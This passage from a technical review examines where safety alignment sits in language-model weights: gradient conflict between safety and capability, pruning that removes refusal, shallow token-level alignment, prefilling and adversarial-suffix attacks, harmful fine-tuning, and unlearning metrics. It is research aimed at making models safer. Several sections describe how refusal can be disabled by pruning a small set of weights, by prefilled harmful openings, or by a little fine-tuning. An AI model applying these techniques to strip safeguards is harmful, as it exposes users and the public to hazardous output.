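Some of the apparent loss of ability was probably a change in how the models answered. After all its heads were trained, one model answered a word problem about frogs with only an incorrect number, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It also refused to work out a babysitter's pay. Changes like these could explain why Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 91.0 to 36.2 when its high-conflict heads were trained, while its MMLU score fell by only three points. If so, the high-conflict heads may matter more for working through a problem in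 writing than for knowledge.

### How well does the score predict the cost?

Cai and colleagues trained each of the four groups separately and compared its average score with the capability lost per point of safety gained. The correlations with the loss of general ability were 0.95 for Llama, 0.73 for Qwen and 0.95 for Mistral.

Each correlation rests on only four points, so it has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Llama and Mistral are borderline, and Qwen falls short. The evidence is stronger when the models are taken together. The score ranked the four groups correctly by loss of MMLU accuracy in all three models, which random orderings would do about once in 14,000 tries. However, the score was also computed using MMLU questions, so this loss is the easiest for it to predict.

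The appendix gives the correlations for each term alone:

| Model | Predictor | Cost in general ability | Cost in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Conflict only | 0.96 | −0.13 |
| | Sensitivity only | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | Combined score | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Qwen | Conflict only | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| | Sensitivity only | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| | Combined score | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | Conflict only | 0.77 | 0.67 |
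| | Sensitivity only | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| | Combined score | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Gradient conflict alone was an inconsistent predictor of capability loss. On Llama, it tracked the loss in general ability slightly better than the combined score did, but it had almost no relation to the drop in MMLU. The sensitivity term clearly helps predict capability loss.

However, in all three models, training the quarter with the least gradient conflict reduced general ability the least for each point of safety gained, by 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13 points. These losses from using gradients alone are close to those from using the combined score, and Mistral's is smaller. The Mistral comparison may be unreliable, because six of the seven benchmark scores for its low-conflict quarter are identical to those for its low-sensitivity quarter and to those for a model trained with DPO. This is almost certainly a copying error.

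The ranking also depends on the examples used to calculate it, so a ranking based on academic questions doesn't measure conflict with ability in general. With 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, the low-conflict quarter still did best on Llama. On Qwen, the high-conflict quarter kept nearly as much general ability (73.9 compared with 74.7) and gained much more safety (84.6 compared with 75.8). With 100 GSM8K problems, the low-conflict quarter was the worst of the four on Llama, with general ability at 54.7. Cai and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate when one is switched off during a long calculation, so the sensitivity term underestimates how much reasoning depends on that head.

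The correlations cover only query matrices. In a separate test on key and value matrices, which determine what each head matches and passes on, the low-conflict group again did better than the high-conflict group, with general ability scores of 45.6 to 19.0 on Llama, 68.2 to 60.1 on Qwen and 24.3 to 23.0 on Mistral. But on Mistral, training all of these matrices preserved more ability (32.8), though with less safety. Cai and colleagues mention only preliminary results for the MLP layers, which process each word position separately and hold most of the weights in these models.

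### What remains after projection

If gradient conflict causes the difference between high- and low-conflict heads, PCGrad should shrink it. Without PCGrad, the low-conflict quarter of heads kept 5.3 more points of general ability than the high-conflict quarter on Llama, 18.5 on Qwen and 13.3 on Mistral. With PCGrad, the gap fell to 2.8 on Llama and 1.6 on Mistral but stayed at 18.5 on Qwen.

Projection removed nearly all of the gap on Mistral. It raised the MMLU score after training high-conflict heads from 27.8 to 51.4, above the original model's 47.0. On Llama, projection removed about half of the overall gap and all of the MMLU gap.

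Cai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a property of the heads that projection can't correct. Qwen's gap has another possible explanation. It lies almost entirely in the two mathematics tests, and PCGrad used gradients from MMLU questions, so it had no direct way to protect mathematics. Training all of Qwen's heads with PCGrad also preserved almost as much general ability as training only the low-conflict quarter (74.1 compared with 74.2), so the loss seen when PCGrad trained only the high-conflict heads did not occur when it trained them along with the rest.

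### Removing a small safety region

CAST is meant to find where a developer can add safety with little loss of capability. A related question is which weights a model already uses to refuse. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter only for refusal.

They scored every weight w on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, and again on 128 ordinary instructions paired with answers. The main score is the average of |w × ∂L/∂w|, where L is the loss on one example. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 scores 0.1.

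Removing the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing, but cut its average accuracy on six language tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests have two options per question and the others have four. The model had therefore lost essentially all the ability these tests measure.

Wei and colleagues therefore took the top q% of weights for safety and left out any that were also in the top p% for ordinary instructions. With p and q both at 5, this selected 2.4% of the weights. Removing them made the model comply with 92% of harmful requests, up from almost none, while accuracy fell to 0.51. The model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, a substantial loss but far better than the earlier result.

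Removing fewer weights mainly weakened the model's resistance to attacks. The 13-billion-parameter model originally resisted nearly all prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of text chosen to prevent refusal. After Wei and colleagues removed 0.93% of its weights, 92% of these attacks succeeded, but the model still refused most plain harmful requests.

They also removed directions instead of individual weights. For each weight matrix, they found the output directions that carried most of the layer's response to the safety examples, excluded any overlap with the main directions for ordinary instructions, and deleted the rest. Deleting six of the 4,096 directions per matrix in the smaller model raised compliance with harmful requests to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58. This is their clearest evidence that a model's refusals can depend on directions it hardly needs for other tasks. Their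 main figures put the safety-critical regions at about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the directions.

The compliance figures may be somewhat too high, because Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was useless. The percentages also don't measure how much of the network is involved in safety. With p and q both set to 5, about half of the top safety weights were also top weights for ordinary instructions, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The small region excludes these shared weights.

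#### Is it the same region each time?

A safety region would be more useful to a developer if searches using different harmful requests found the same weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with ten sets of harmful requests on four models. They measured overlap as the number of weights found with all ten sets divided by the number found with at least one.

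The gradient-based score gave an overlap of 0.28 to 0.46. Removing the weights that also served ordinary instructions lowered the overlap to between 0.15 and 0.26. A second score from Wei and colleagues, based on the sizes of weights and activations, gave 0.55 to 0.72 before the removal and 0.25 to 0.37 after it.

These figures understate how much the regions share, because a ten-way comparison is very strict. If ten regions of equal size all shared the same 80% of their weights and had nothing else in common, the overlap would be only 0.29. The real regions probably share less than 80%, since their remaining weights are likely to overlap in part, but ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. The results suggest that the regions share a core set of weights, while the rest vary with the data. For datasets that each covered one kind of harm, the regions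 overlapped more when the requests were more similar in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77.

Li and colleagues didn't test whether removing each region disabled refusal equally well, so low overlap might mean that a model needs several sets of weights to refuse. Other work supports the idea that only a few parts are necessary. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that safety collapsed across languages when neurons specific to harmful requests were switched off, while switching off the same number at random had a negligible effect. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites earlier studies that attribute safety to less than 1% of parameters, though some place these in attention layers and others in MLP layers.

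### Looking for a safety subspace

A safety region could also be a set of directions that each involve many weights. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that the change from a base model to its safety-trained version reveals such directions. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters.

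The researchers subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. They either kept only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay in the strongest alignment directions, or removed that part and kept the rest.

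If these directions were specific to safety, keeping them should preserve much more of the harmful update's effect than of the mathematics update's. Ponkshe and colleagues used two controls with the same number of directions, one drawn at random from the same decomposition and the other from a random matrix. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having a model rate answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

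The strongest alignment directions held no more of either update's energy than the controls did, but they had more effect on behaviour. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when only half of the directions were kept. On Llama 2, for example, the full mathematics update raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30, and the part in the alignment directions raised it to 0.26, which is 60% of the full gain.

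| Model | Accuracy gain, alignment directions | Accuracy gain, random matrix | Harm increase, alignment directions | Harm increase, random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

Alignment directions increased both usefulness and harmfulness in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour is generally sensitive along these directions, and that safety is entangled with general learning.

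Compared with random directions, the alignment directions preserved about 12 percentage points more of the accuracy gain on average and 24 points more of the harm increase. This is only weak evidence that alignment directions matter more for safety than for mathematics, because the accuracies are rounded to two decimals and the two scales aren't directly comparable. The difference is also far too small to show a clean separation between safety and mathematics.

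The results on mixed data matter most for a defence. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of the alignment directions from the update, usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Usefulness fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so removing the alignment directions was the worse defence. In the two models they checked, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a percentage point and refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 3% to 6%, so neither a general loss of ability nor indiscriminate refusal explains the results.

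Repeat tests used a subspace from targeted safety training, but this training was weak. It lowered Llama 2's harmfulness rating only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat version, so the subspace provides little evidence about safety.

#### Mode subspace overlap

Perhaps the safety directions lie outside the strongest ones from alignment. To check this, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly, using a measure called mode subspace overlap. For each update, they took the fewest directions that held a chosen share of its energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices whose columns are these directions, k₁ and k₂ in number, the overlap is

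‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. With 100 and 400 directions out of 4,096, this is about 0.10.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap the most, since they push safety in opposite directions and the measure ignores sign. That pair did not overlap the most in any model or layer. In the main comparison, the mathematics and harmful updates did.

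A shared starting point could explain some of this. The mathematics and harmful updates both start from the aligned model and come from short runs with the same settings, while the alignment update starts from the base model and covers the developer's whole post-training. This explanation fits the safety-tuned models less well, because in those models the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update.

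Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. Activations can share a subspace and still be separable. For example, if harmful prompts gave the points (5, 1) and (−3, 1), and harmless ones gave (4, −1) and (−6, −1), each pair would span the whole plane, but the sign of the second number would separate the two pairs. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier using the activations of a single attention head could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy for about half of the heads.

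### How both findings can hold

Wei and colleagues found small regions of the network that a model depends on for refusal but hardly uses for other tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions in which safety training changes the weights also affect other tasks. A network with three weights can have both properties. Suppose that weight *a* helps the model understand a request, *b* turns that understanding into a refusal, and *c* turns it into a useful answer. The strength of refusal is *a* × *b*, performance on tasks is *a* × *c*, and all three weights equal 1.

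Setting b to zero stops refusals and leaves task performance unchanged. Wei and colleagues' method would find b, because a and b score high for safety, a and c score high for the task, and removing the parameters in the second set from the first leaves only b. But the gradient of refusal strength is (1, 1, 0) and that of task performance is (1, 0, 1), so their cosine is 0.5. Training the model to refuse along its gradient would change a as well as b, and the change to a would also affect the task.

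In this network, the direction of b alone is a safety-specific subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues' method would miss it because they took the strongest directions of safety training without removing those that also serve other tasks. Wei and colleagues did remove those shared directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' negative result therefore applies to the subspaces they tested and doesn't rule out smaller or nonlinear structures.

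Real models seem to have weights that safety and capability share. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a neuron in an MLP layer receives input from only one word position at a time, so it can't identify by itself which word in a request is harmful. It has to transform signals from other parts of the network. A few such neurons could be essential for refusal and still depend on parts of the network that the model uses for everything.

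A part of the network that is necessary for safety now may still be easy to bypass with further training. Wei and colleagues froze the top-scoring safety weights and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions. After 50 examples, it complied with 91% of harmful requests whether they had frozen none of its weights or 48% of them. In the three-weight network, training could leave b fixed and add a weight d that cancels it, making the strength of refusal a × (b − d). Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction in their appendix: researchers can often find a direction that controls refusal in one version of a model, but it may not be specific to safety or keep its role after further training.

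Even if refusal can be removed with little loss of capability, a developer may not be able to add it with so little loss. Deleting b does not affect performance on the task, but ordinary safety training also changes a. To avoid this, a developer would have to train only weights like b. Choosing low-conflict heads only roughly achieves this, because each head contains hundreds of thousands of weights, which may include both kinds. The MLP layers may also be a better place to look than attention, since Wei and colleagues found less overlap there between safety and ordinary instructions.

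## Why refusal gradients can miss the harmful knowledge underneath

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. The gradient of a refusal loss would then mostly describe how to change the opening of a response, and its cosine similarity with a capability gradient might reveal little about hazardous knowledge.

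### Safety in the first few tokens

The chat models that Qi and colleagues studied nearly always begin their refusals with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To see how much these openings matter, the researchers took the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, began each response with the first words of a refusal, and had the models continue it. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the resulting responses harmful.

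| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The weights are the same in every row, so the base models still had all the knowledge behind their harmful answers. They had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows an apology.

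The chat models seem to rely on the same shortcut. Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the 330 requests and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position in those answers. The KL divergence between the two was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on. So once a harmful answer has started, the chat model continues it much as the base model would, which suggests safety training left most of the knowledge in place.

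In the extreme case, safety training could cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave the rest of the answer certain once that token appears. The probability of the whole answer would be 0 × 1 = 0, so the model would look safe as long as it chose its own first token. But anything that gets a response past its opening without a refusal also bypasses most of the safety training.

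A fine-tuning experiment supports this view. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues used a loss that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens only weakly, the rate rose to 4.6%.

### Does the gradient fade along the response?

The training data is part of the explanation. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalize.

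Bach and colleagues argue that the gradient itself also weakens at later positions in the response. They define the gradient magnitude at position t as the length of ∇ log P(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the request, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the response before it. They expect this magnitude to fall because later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradient, and because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

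Neither reason is convincing. These models are transformers, in which every token passes through the same number of layers and the same weights, and attention connects it directly to all earlier tokens. A later token's loss does send gradient back through earlier positions, but this is part of the later token's own gradient and does not make it smaller. Both reasons would also apply to any long text, yet fine-tuning can teach models to write long mathematical solutions.

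The evidence from Bach and colleagues is indirect too. Besides measuring KL divergence, they count "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does, and treat them as signs of incomplete safety training. In harmful contexts they found about 45 of these tokens at the first positions and 35 at later ones. But probabilities add up to one, so the base model must favour some tokens wherever the two models differ. The count was also highest at the start, where safety training had the most effect.

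Qi and colleagues found that the first few tokens had much larger gradient norms than the rest, but they were training a safe chat model on harmful answers, which is the reverse of refusal training.

### The autoregressive consistency theorem

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time and base each on the text so far. Autoregressive consistency is their tendency to continue a text the way it began. Once a refusal has started, the base model can already finish it, so the later tokens provide little training signal.

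The reason is that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits equals the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the correct first token of its response to a harmful request, the gradient for that token's logit is −0.98. If the model gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", the gradient is only −0.01.

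Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem with two main assumptions:

- For every response in the safety data and any ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.
- The matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters has a norm of at most C.

Each token after t_c then has a gradient with norm less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε), which is about 0.14C when ε = 0.01. In a response of T tokens, the tokens after t_c together contribute at most T − t_c times this bound.

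The bound holds for DPO as well as for supervised training on refusals. In DPO it also covers the later tokens of the harmful response, which the base model continues just as readily. Even a loss that trains directly against harmful answers could therefore produce little gradient on their later parts, where the hazardous details usually are.

The full theorem extends this from one step to a full training run. Under added limits on curvature, the length of the loss gradient and the learning rate, predictions at later positions stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

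#### How far the theorem reaches

The limit on the learning rate is so strict that the opening can hardly change either. If the tolerance for later positions is 0.01 and the same C applies at the start of the response, training can change the probability of any one opening token by only about 5 percentage points, which would not teach a model to refuse. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that training can transform the opening while leaving the rest of the response nearly unchanged. The bound for a single step doesn't have this problem.

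The assumption of near-certainty is also too strong. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the actual next token in refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption, since ordinary language offers many ways to continue. But with ε = 0.5 the bound is 2C per token, which is weaker than the limit of about 1.4C that applies to any token regardless of probability. They did not measure gradient lengths.

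To explain shallow alignment, it might be enough to assume that the base model continues refusals with roughly the right probabilities, even if no single token is certain. The average of ∇ log π over tokens drawn from the model itself is zero, so the gradients of later tokens should mostly cancel across examples. The gradients of the opening don't cancel, because the base model rarely refuses and nearly every example pushes it towards the same few words. Comparing the length of the average gradient at each position with the average length of the individual gradients would test this.

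### Training safety at later positions

If later positions lack a training signal, supplying one should extend safety further into the response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, and in half the cases they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve usefulness. When given the start of a harmful answer, the original model continued it harmfully 42–57% of the time, and the retrained model did so 3–5% of the time. The retrained model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, while its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection.

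Lyu and colleagues compared three kinds of further training on the same model. They tested responses with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text, either at the start or after part of a refusal. They counted a response as unsafe if the next 50 tokens contained no common refusal phrase.

| Further training | Unsafe, harmful text at the start | Unsafe, harmful text later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
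| Refusing after a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Refusing after harmful text at later positions | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The model remained highly vulnerable after more training on ordinary refusals, and training it to refuse after a harmful opening only partly helped it refuse later in the response. Safety thus depends heavily on where in the response the model was trained to refuse.

Bach and colleagues instead penalised the tokens the base model favoured in harmful contexts and trained the model towards an exaggerated version of its own safety training. Harmful continuations fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama 2, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1, from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5 and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3, while MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals. In a separate test on Llama 3.1, they penalised the same kind of token during generation, without changing the weights, and the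 rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The chat model's later predictions must therefore have contained some push towards safety, though too weak to decide the outcome.

These results show that models can learn safe behaviour at later token positions when the data or the loss encourages it. They don't establish why ordinary training fails there, because every successful method changed both the training contexts and the gradient. They also don't show that the models lost any knowledge. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues still used refusals as the target, so their models learned to refuse at more points. Bach and colleagues mostly penalised tokens for punctuation, formatting and common words, which contain few hazardous facts.

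### What a refusal gradient describes

If refusal training mostly affects the opening of a response, its gradient describes the mechanism that starts a refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found evidence for this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Training on only the first token of a refusal moved the activations partly along this direction, while training on other kinds of response moved them the opposite way. The changes were concentrated in the equivalent of one to three directions, and more varied refusal openings spread them over more directions. Repeated openings may therefore partly explain the low-rank safety gradients that Zhang and colleagues reported.

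The refusal switch isn't very specific to harmful requests, according to Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. For each of a set of harmless prompts that look risky, they computed one gradient for refusing and one for answering helpfully. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from refusing harmful requests were more similar to those from refusing the harmless prompts than to those from answering them. Some of that similarity probably comes from shared wording, but it means that a step towards refusing harmful requests can also make the model more likely to refuse harmless ones.

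Low conflict between refusal and capability gradients may therefore show only that the mechanism that triggers refusal is small. It doesn't show whether a developer could remove the hazardous knowledge without damaging useful knowledge.

#### Two models with the same refusal gradient

Consider two constructed models that each have three parameters, s, k and m. In both, s is the refusal switch. The model refuses a harmful request with probability σ(s), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The other two parameters store knowledge of chemistry:

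- In the shared model, the probability of a correct answer is σ(k) for benign and hazardous questions alike, and m does nothing.
- In the separate model, it is σ(k) for benign questions and σ(m) for hazardous ones.

Suppose both models refuse half of all harmful requests and know 80% of the answers of each kind. The gradients of the cross-entropy losses, in the order (s, k, m), are:

| Loss | Shared model | Separate model |
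|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | (−0.5, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 0) |
| Benign chemistry | (0, −0.2, 0) | (0, −0.2, 0) |
| Hazardous chemistry | (0, −0.2, 0) | (0, 0, −0.2) |

The refusal gradient has a cosine of 0 with the benign gradient in both models. A developer could train either model to refuse 99% of harmful requests without making it worse at benign chemistry, but anyone who later reset s would get hazardous answers that were still 80% correct.

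The hazardous gradient distinguishes the two models. Its cosine with the benign gradient is 1 in the shared model, so each step that removes hazardous knowledge removes an equal amount of benign knowledge, and projecting out the benign gradient leaves no gradient to train on. In the separate model the cosine is 0, so a developer could remove all the hazardous knowledge without losing any benign knowledge.

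Refusal in a real model also depends on recognising that a request is harmful, so its refusal gradient would overlap somewhat with the gradients for other abilities. But recognising a request for a dangerous recipe takes much less knowledge than writing the recipe, so even this overlap would be a poor guide to how the model stores the recipe.

### Measuring the knowledge instead

A researcher can check how much of a refusal measurement comes from the switch by calculating the gradient at each token position. The gradient of the whole response is the sum of the gradients g_t of its tokens, so the inner product divides exactly:

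⟨g_safe, g_cap⟩ = Σ ⟨g_t, g_cap⟩

If the first five tokens contribute −0.03 and the rest contribute 0.02, the total of −0.01 doesn't show either the conflict in the opening or the benefit in the explanation that follows. If nearly all of the gradient's length comes from the opening, the cosine mostly reflects the opening.

Even a complete breakdown of a refusal loss contains no hazardous facts. For those, the loss has to include the hazardous content itself. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, make a similar point about training. They note that refusal training does not directly remove harmful knowledge, and they add a second loss, called negative preference optimization (NPO), that makes harmful responses less likely. The gradient of the NPO loss is

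2r^β / (1 + r^β) × ∇ log π(h),

where h is the harmful response, r is its probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. At the start r is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so the gradient doesn't vanish as it does for a KL loss. As the response becomes less likely, the multiplier shrinks and training slows down.

#### Leaving out the opening

A loss on a complete harmful response can still mostly measure the refusal switch. In the shared model, the log-probability of a correct hazardous answer is log(1 − σ(s)) + log σ(k), because the model must both not refuse and know the answer. The gradient of this is (−0.5, 0.2, 0), and its cosine with the corresponding gradient for benign chemistry is only 0.37, although the knowledge is completely shared. If the model refused 98% of harmful requests, the cosine would be 0.20, so stronger refusal makes the knowledge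 appear more separable.

Zhao and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained models with NPO alone. The predictions changed mainly at the first few tokens, even though the loss covered the whole harmful response. Making the opening less likely is enough to make the whole answer unlikely.

The solution is to show the model the request and the beginning of the answer but leave them out of the loss:

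L_content = −Σ log π(h_t | x, h_<t), summed over t > k,

where k is now the length of the opening. In the shared model, this leaves only the log σ(k) term and gives the correct cosine of 1. The gradient of this loss is a knowledge gradient, as opposed to a refusal gradient. Researchers who study unlearning compute gradients of this kind on their forget sets.

Adding NPO to refusal training made only a small difference in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. On Llama 3 8B, training the model to refuse even after a harmful start to its answer reduced the success rate of attacks that use such starts from 54.7% to 7.1%, and adding NPO reduced it to 5.5%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, was almost the same, at 56.4% and 56.5%. On Gemma 2 2B, attack success was 1.0% without NPO and 0.9% with it, while HellaSwag accuracy fell from 51.3% to 50.4%. Attack success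 depends on refusal as well as knowledge, so these figures don't measure how much knowledge NPO removed. A lower probability for one written answer doesn't measure it either, since the model might give the same information in other words.

A content loss can also miss hazardous knowledge, because the facts a model predicts most confidently contribute least to the gradient. If the model assigns a hazardous fact a probability of 0.99, the error is only about 0.01, by the same arithmetic as in the consistency theorem. Most of the tokens in a hazardous answer are also ordinary grammar and formatting, which benign answers share, so a high cosine with benign text might reflect shared language instead of shared knowledge. To reduce both problems, a researcher can restrict the loss to the tokens that state the facts, use enough examples to pass a split-half test, and compare the result with harmless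 technical answers written in the same form.

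## Comparing the gradients of hazardous and useful knowledge

A researcher can test whether knowledge is separable by comparing the gradients of the forget set and the retain set. Most studies that do this use invented facts or image categories instead of hazardous science, and their results vary greatly with what the model has to forget.

### The G-effect

Much of the evidence from language models comes from TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors. Its creators used GPT-4 to invent author profiles and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

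Wang and colleagues used TOFU to compare unlearning objectives by their G-effect, short for gradient effect. If L is the ordinary prediction loss and L_u is the objective that the unlearning method minimises, the two G-effects at each training step are:

- unlearning G-effect: e_u = ⟨∇L(forget set), ∇L_u⟩
- retaining G-effect: e_r = ⟨∇L(retain set), ∇L_u⟩

To first order, a step raises a loss when its G-effect is negative. A good objective therefore has a strongly negative e_u, and an e_r of zero or above. The two signs define four regions:

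| | e_r ≥ 0 | e_r < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| e_u < 0 | Region 2: forgets and retains | Region 3: forgets but does damage |
| e_u ≥ 0 | Region 1: retains but doesn't forget | Region 4: does neither |

The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of Regions 2 and 3, but its definitions give the version above.

In the plane that contains the forget and retain gradients, Region 2 is a wedge as wide as the angle between them. It spans 90 degrees if the gradients are at right angles and 26 degrees if their cosine is 0.9. Wang and colleagues note that an ideal objective is conceptually possible as long as the two gradients differ. But a narrow wedge allows little forgetting per step, so the existence of a good direction is weak evidence that the knowledge is separable.

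#### What it showed about the objectives

Gradient ascent, the simplest objective, maximises the forget loss, so it reaches Region 2 only if the inner product of the forget and retain gradients is zero or negative.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget 5% of the authors in about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, e_u fell from about 0 to −350,000, and e_r followed a similar path on a similar scale. If e_u and e_r were equal, each step would raise the retain loss as fast as the forget loss, so the forgetting would not be selective.

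They blame the way gradient ascent weights tokens, arguing that tokens the model has already forgotten receive ever more weight because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. This overstates the effect, because the gradient of p shrinks as p does. The gradient of log p with respect to the correct token's logit is 1 − p. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, 1/p grows 500-fold, but this gradient only roughly doubles.

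The problem is more likely that the push never fades, so training keeps changing the model after it has lost the fact. Wang and colleagues propose weighted gradient ascent, which makes the push fade by multiplying each token's term by a power of p. NPO's push also fades, but NPO applies one weight to a whole answer. This weighting tended to favour answers whose removal did little damage, although those answers also contributed less to forgetting. Wang and colleagues improved NPO by weighting each token separately.

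Preference optimization instead trains the model to give a new answer to each question. Its G-effect indicated forgetting only in the early steps. Later steps could even help the model relearn the original answers.

The final models mostly fit these patterns. The table gives extraction strength, which is higher when a model can reproduce the original answer with less help. Every method included a KL penalty to preserve knowledge about the retained authors.

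| Method | Retained authors | Forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| NPO with token weights | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Preference optimization | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Preference optimization made the answers it was meant to remove easier to extract than before. Like refusal training, it taught the model to give different answers without removing the knowledge. Among the methods that did remove knowledge, even the best reduced extraction strength by about 40% on the authors the model was meant to remember.

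A G-effect is an inner product, so it grows with the lengths of both gradients. The benchmark runs used AdamW and capped the gradient's length at 1, so a G-effect 100 times as large doesn't mean 100 times the damage. Gradient length also complicates comparisons between layers. Gradient ascent had its largest G-effects in the first 11 layers, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of damage to general knowledge, but longer gradients in those layers could produce the same pattern. Computing a cosine for each layer would help distinguish between these explanations.

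### How coupling depends on the task

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* uses the term coupling for the cosine between the forget and retain gradients. Positive coupling means that raising the forget loss also raises the retain loss. Coupling was small when an image classifier had to forget a whole class, such as all pictures of one kind of animal. It was close to 1 when the classifier had to forget a random 10% of its training images, and also high for TOFU.

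The result for random images is unsurprising because both sets are samples of the same data. It also depends on how training ended. At an exact minimum of the combined loss, the two sets' gradients would have a cosine of −1 if they were nonzero, as in multi-task learning. Weight decay or unfinished training can prevent this.

TOFU is more informative because facts about one invented author don't depend on facts about another, so the high coupling probably comes from the shared format and style of the answers.

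#### Forgetting despite high coupling

The same paper introduces an unlearning method called ROSU (retain-orthogonal surrogate unlearning). At each step, it:

1. finds the small movement of a chosen length that raises the forget loss most while staying at a right angle to the retain gradient;
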